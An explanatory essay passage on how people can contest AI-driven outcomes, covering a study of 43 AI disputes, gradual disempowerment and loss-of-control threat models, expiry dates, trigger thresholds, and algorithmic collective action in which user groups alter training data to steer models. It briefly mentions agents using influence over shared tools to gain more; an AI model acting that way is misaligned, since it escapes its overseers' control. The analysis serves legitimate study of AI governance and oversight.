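Whoever issues the identifiers can shut a firm out, and which harms count depends on who chooses the measures. If the depot company bought a haulier, it could use a complaint about hospital goods as an excuse to reserve slots for its own lorries. Reid and colleagues warn that firms can become locked in to one supplier's identity system. They also describe the risk of "substrate capture", in which agents with influence over shared tools and reputation scores may use that influence to gain more.

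Firms should be able to take their identifiers and records to another provider. Anyone the operator excludes should be told why and be able to appeal to an outside body. Emergency powers should expire unless somebody renews them. Reid and colleagues want to keep the thresholds for automatic pauses secret, so an independent auditor should check them for bias.

A regulator could go further and put three separate bodies in charge of the identifiers, the records and the complaints respectively. No single body would have so much power, but the pharmacist might have to ring all three, as she rang the four kinds of firm before. One of them should have to take her complaint, collect what it needs from the others and send her the answer.

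## How challenges fail, above all against slow change

A challenge can end in a court victory or an apology and still leave people no better off. Suppose a regulator slows the pricing programs down after the driver's complaint, and a year later petrol costs 10 cents a litre less. If the cost of crude oil fell by the same amount over that year, the challenge achieved nothing. Three tests help to judge a result like this:

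1. Did the outcome change by more than it would have without the challenge?
2. Did the process behind the outcome change?
3. Would the next person in the same position fare better?

A refund fails all three tests because it doesn't change the price. A new rule can change the process and still fail the other two, as Perth's rule did when petrol sellers learned to raise prices together under it. The third test matters most when nobody chose the outcome, because the process continues after any one complaint ends.

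### Results of 43 disputes about AI

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* follows 43 disputes from the first complaint to the latest result. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", which gave 296 results. They added cases from the press and two earlier studies, listed 87 candidates and kept 43. Each case had to involve identifiable people making a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. They stopped adding cases when they were no longer learning anything from new ones.

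By the study's coding, public-interest groups took part in 31 cases and affected individuals in 26, but individuals acted alone in only two. People objected to an institution's practices, such as secrecy or poor oversight, in 30 cases, and to particular outputs of a system in only 15. The study sorted institutions' responses into six types.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that the chatbot that had misinformed a passenger was a separate legal entity |
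| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
| Defend the system | The UK prime minister described an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades as "robust" |
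| Keep it secret | Idaho said that the formula behind its care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Arkansas made exceptions for people who sued over cuts to home care, but resisted a wider audit |

The results below overlap, because one dispute could have several.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Affected individuals got compensation or had their position restored | 7 |
| The institution repaired or withdrew the system | 21 |
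| Laws, policies or services changed more widely | 15 |
| A symbolic response or none | 6 |
| Nothing yet, with the dispute still open | 7 |

In 30 cases the system or the wider rules changed, but in 23 of those the people directly affected got neither compensation nor restitution. No case brought relief to individuals without some wider change. That is surprising, since the researchers observe that institutions often help individuals in order to avoid changing anything else. Perhaps such settlements are common but rarely reported in the news.

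Five factors influenced how challenges turned out: whether people could trace a tangible harm to someone, whether they formed a visible coalition, how much the institution would lose by changing, whether anybody could enforce a decision, and how the challengers framed their complaint. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in another. The British government dropped the A-level algorithm within days because the harm was obvious and teachers' grades were available instead. European regulators fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no presence in the EU.

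Even a successful challenge can take more than a decade to produce a remedy. In Idaho, people whose care budgets had shrunk sued in 2012. When the state refused to reveal its formula, they argued instead that it had given them no real chance to contest the cuts. The state agreed in 2017 to replace the formula. A court held it in contempt in 2025 for failing to do so, and by 2026 it still had not finished the replacement.

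The figures are not reliable success rates. The researchers chose well-publicised cases for their variety and drew partly on earlier research into institutions that had dropped an algorithm, which probably makes withdrawals look more common than they are. They had no comparison group, so they can't rule out that some institutions would have dropped their systems anyway. Some of the coding is also generous. The table records compensation in a lawsuit over McDonald's timekeeping software, though the study's summary describes that case as ongoing. It also counts San Francisco's 2019 ban on police facial recognition as a lasting reform, though voters weakened the city's oversight of surveillance in 2024.

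The selection rule matters even more for the driver. The researchers included only challenges aimed at an identifiable organisation, which left out outcomes that nobody decided. The closest case is Workday's, and they attribute its slow progress partly to responsibility being spread over many employers. Challenges to outcomes with no decision-maker probably do worse than the 43 they studied.

### Scapegoats, exceptions, vetoes and delays

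A challenge can fail when an institution finds a culprit and carries on as before. In 2023 Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". He may have been right, and the department did later change its policies. If it had only punished the officers, the next false match would have gone to other officers working in the same way. Two warning signs are an inquiry that ends as soon as it finds someone to blame and an error rate that stays the same after that person has left.

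An institution can also correct individual cases without correcting the pattern. Suppose a program wrongly cuts 1,000 people's home care every year. If 50 of them appeal and 45 win, officials can truthfully say that 90% of appeals succeed, while 955 people still get too little care. If complainants keep winning and the number of complaints doesn't fall, the institution is probably not learning from the complaints.

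Too many rights to object can be as bad as too few. In the old Polish parliament, any member could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III in the eighteenth century, only one session passed any laws. The same could happen at the goods depot if every firm could block a change to the booking rules. If each firm has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a proposal has a 36% chance of getting past 20 firms and an 8% chance of getting past 50. The old rules then survive even if hardly anyone wants them. People therefore need a right to be heard by a body that can decide against them, and that body needs a deadline. If the firms that profit from the current rules file most of the objections, they are probably using the procedure to stall.

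Finally, a remedy can come too late, as it would for the patient who missed her dialysis. With many changes, it is harder to tell whether they can still be reversed. For the largest changes, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful definition, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Depending on AI does not meet that definition by itself. The sign to look for is the loss of ways to reverse the change, for instance because an organisation has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand.

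Contracts can also prevent a company from reversing a decision. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. Employees have protested since 2021 against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, but its terms prevent Google from withdrawing the service.

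### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be the hardest outcome to challenge. It argues that societies serve people's interests as well as they do partly because people steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. In the United States, workers' pay has long made up about 60% of national output. Even beliefs need people to hold them, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out. Nobody designed this dependence to protect people, and people hardly notice it because they have never lived without it.

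AI could weaken this dependence without any system trying to seize power. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains on its rivals, who then copy it. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its revenue from AI firms and less from workers, so it has less reason to educate people or listen to them. If machines also do the work of police and soldiers, fewer people can refuse a bad order. AI systems also write more of what people read, and ideas can spread without benefiting their readers.

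Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which a healthy state might correct a failing economy, or a free press might correct the state, can carry harmful influence just as easily. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on their work or taxes. If voters then let the state regulate AI-made culture to protect them from manipulation, the state gains power over what they believe.

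Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their reasons to act. It wrongly states that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Their governments have spent heavily on citizens while giving them little say, which is the more relevant warning because people could grow richer as they lose influence. Norway is a more hopeful example, since it was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969 and it remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their state still depends on them.

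### No event, no baseline and no outside reviewer

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that gradual loss of control has no single agent behind it and no single defining event. For example, a benefits agency might let AI draft its decisions on appeals, later let officials approve the drafts in batches, and later still stop replacing officials who retire. People could object to any of these steps, but each is small and saves money, and none is the moment when people lost control. There is also no office that could take a complaint about the whole trend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having no defined seat of authority and no designed control system.

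A baseline is just as hard to find. Economists could compare petrol prices in towns with and without pricing programs, but there is no world without AI to compare with ours. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of the systems they want to measure have no external reference point. Income is a poor guide to harm because the economy may be booming anyway. Satisfaction is not much better, since AI-made culture may change what people want. Countries that adopt AI slowly might serve as a comparison, but competition from faster countries affects them too.

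The courts, parliaments and newspapers that would usually review a change like this may themselves come to rely on AI for research and drafting. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that whenever an institution bypasses human judgment, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next decision. Eventually they can still vote but have no real power. People could use a second AI system to check the first, but if they can no longer judge the first system's work, they would have trouble judging the second's.

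### Whether people would let it happen

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each loss of influence leads to another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they leave out the reactions that would slow this down, as people notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals who may organise better. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won contract terms that limit the use of AI.

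Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The EU has stronger job protection than the United States, and China's ruling party controls AI more tightly. Fear of advanced AI could even cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, which could redirect or stop its development. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

This is a strong objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. The writers had power because the studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power. The machine-breakers, who had less of it, failed. Resistance therefore has the best chance early. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

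Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, makes a different objection. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own it. As long as AI systems do what their owners want, Davidson expects power to concentrate among a few people rather than humans losing it altogether. He guesses that either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI leaving everyone powerless. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, and that people would have time to respond to a gradual problem as it emerges.

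Formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the name of a king who has no say over them. English kings did notice that they were losing their powers, though, and Charles I fought a civil war to keep his. If Davidson is right, a challenger would at least know who had the power to change things. But whoever holds that power also needs a duty to answer the challenge, and owners who no longer need anyone's work may see little reason to accept one.

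The advice to wait seems the weakest part of Davidson's case, because it assumes that people will still be able to respond later. But it is a reason to avoid strict, permanent rules based on today's guesses. Low-effort measures that preserve people's ability to respond make sense whether or not he is right.

### Expiry dates

Slow change lacks an event that people can challenge, and an expiry date creates one. Since 1689 the English, and later British, Parliament has had to keep renewing the law on military discipline. Today that law lapses unless Parliament passes a new Act every five years, so ministers have to come back and ask for one. Similarly, a legislature could let AI decide benefit appeals for three years, after which the work would return to officials unless the legislature voted to continue. That vote is a decision, and people can contest it in the usual ways. Regular votes also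 come a little closer to the joint control that Cordelli wants than a right to object does.

Renewal can become a habit. The British House of Commons had to vote every six months on whether to keep temporary pandemic powers, and it renewed them each time. Refusing to renew also has to be practical, and it isn't if an agency has already dismissed the officials who used to decide appeals.

The agency could deal with this by having officials decide a random tenth of appeals. If it receives 20,000 a year and an official can decide 200, this takes ten officials. They would keep their skills and could train others if the legislature refused to renew. Their decisions would also provide a baseline for comparison with the AI's. If officials allowed 40% of appeals and the AI allowed 30%, somebody would have to explain the gap. This works for one agency at a time, and it can't measure a change in society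 as a whole.

### Trigger levels fixed in advance

People may agree that a slow change could go too far but disagree every year about whether it has. Legislators could settle this in advance by setting a trigger level. As with a limit on air pollution, an authority would have to publish a plan once a measure crossed that level. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how complex laws have become. They also list as an open research question the level at which human influence becomes critically weak, so legislators would have to pick a somewhat arbitrary number, as they do for speed limits.

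A threshold meant to catch slow change needs a fixed baseline. Suppose a rule takes effect only when the share of public decisions made by people falls by 5% or more in a year. If the share falls by 4% every year, the rule never takes effect, yet after 17 years the share has halved. A rule that compared the current share with the share in a fixed year, such as 2026, would catch this decline.

Counting the decisions that people still make can also mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied how people use AI models in real conversations, argues that deferring to an AI disempowers people only if it distorts their beliefs, values or actions. A count can also hide a loss of human control, because an official who approves 500 AI recommendations a day still counts as a human decision-maker. An auditor could test the official's oversight by adding deliberately flawed recommendations to the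 queue. If the official caught 80 out of 100 one year and 50 the next, oversight would be weakening even though a person still signed every decision.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more valuable AI becomes, the more firms gain by evading a limit, and countries without one may pull ahead. Treaties can help. According to Chin, scientists warned in 1974 that common refrigerants might destroy the ozone layer, and a global agreement to phase them out took effect in 1989. But fifteen years is a long time in AI. Manufacturers could also find substitutes for the refrigerants, while general AI capabilities are, as Chin notes, largely desirable, which makes them difficult to restrict at the source.

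### Acting together when there is nobody to petition

Sometimes people can change an outcome without persuading anyone in charge. Researchers call one way of doing so algorithmic collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) sets out how it works. A firm trains a program on data from its users. A group of users agrees to change the data that its members supply. If the group supplies a share α of all the data, the firm trains its program on this mixture:

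α × the group's altered data + (1 − α) × everyone else's data

The larger α is, the further the group can usually steer the program. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a music service whose users coordinate changes to their playlists. One altered playlist makes little difference, but a large enough group can steer the recommendations while leaving other users' recommendations mostly unchanged. The method takes little technical skill, though nobody had yet built an app to organise it.

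People with a common aim often split into several groups. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derived limits on how much such groups can achieve. A group can calculate its own limits even if it knows only part of what the others are doing. The limits held for programs trained on artificial data and on US census data that the researchers had altered in the way such groups would.

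The driver could try something similar. In the earlier example, a station that cut its margin from 11 cents to 9 lost 200 euros a day once its rivals matched the cut. Suppose some drivers agree to buy from whichever station cuts first and to stay with it after the others match. If 6% of the other four stations' sales move to that station, it sells 12,400 litres a day instead of 10,000. At 9 cents a litre it earns 1,116 euros, slightly more than the 1,100 it earned before the cut. The drivers lose nothing by staying, because all five stations then charge the same.

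This would take about 840 drivers who each buy 40 litres every two weeks. They would need an app to tell them who had cut prices first, and they would have to keep this up long enough for the programs to learn that price cuts are profitable. Drivers who didn't take part would get the cheaper petrol too, so many would be tempted to leave the effort to others. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites an older theory that collective action needs a critical mass, a minimum number of people or amount of money, to get started.

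Collective action also works only while a system depends on the people who take part. If a group supplies 5% of a program's training data and the firm then adds enough machine-made data to multiply the total by five, the group's share falls to 1%. Drivers lose their leverage over filling stations if most of the petrol goes to automated delivery fleets. Google's employees had leverage over Project Maven, and the people who build AI may keep theirs longer than most. But *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* found little research on how they could use it.
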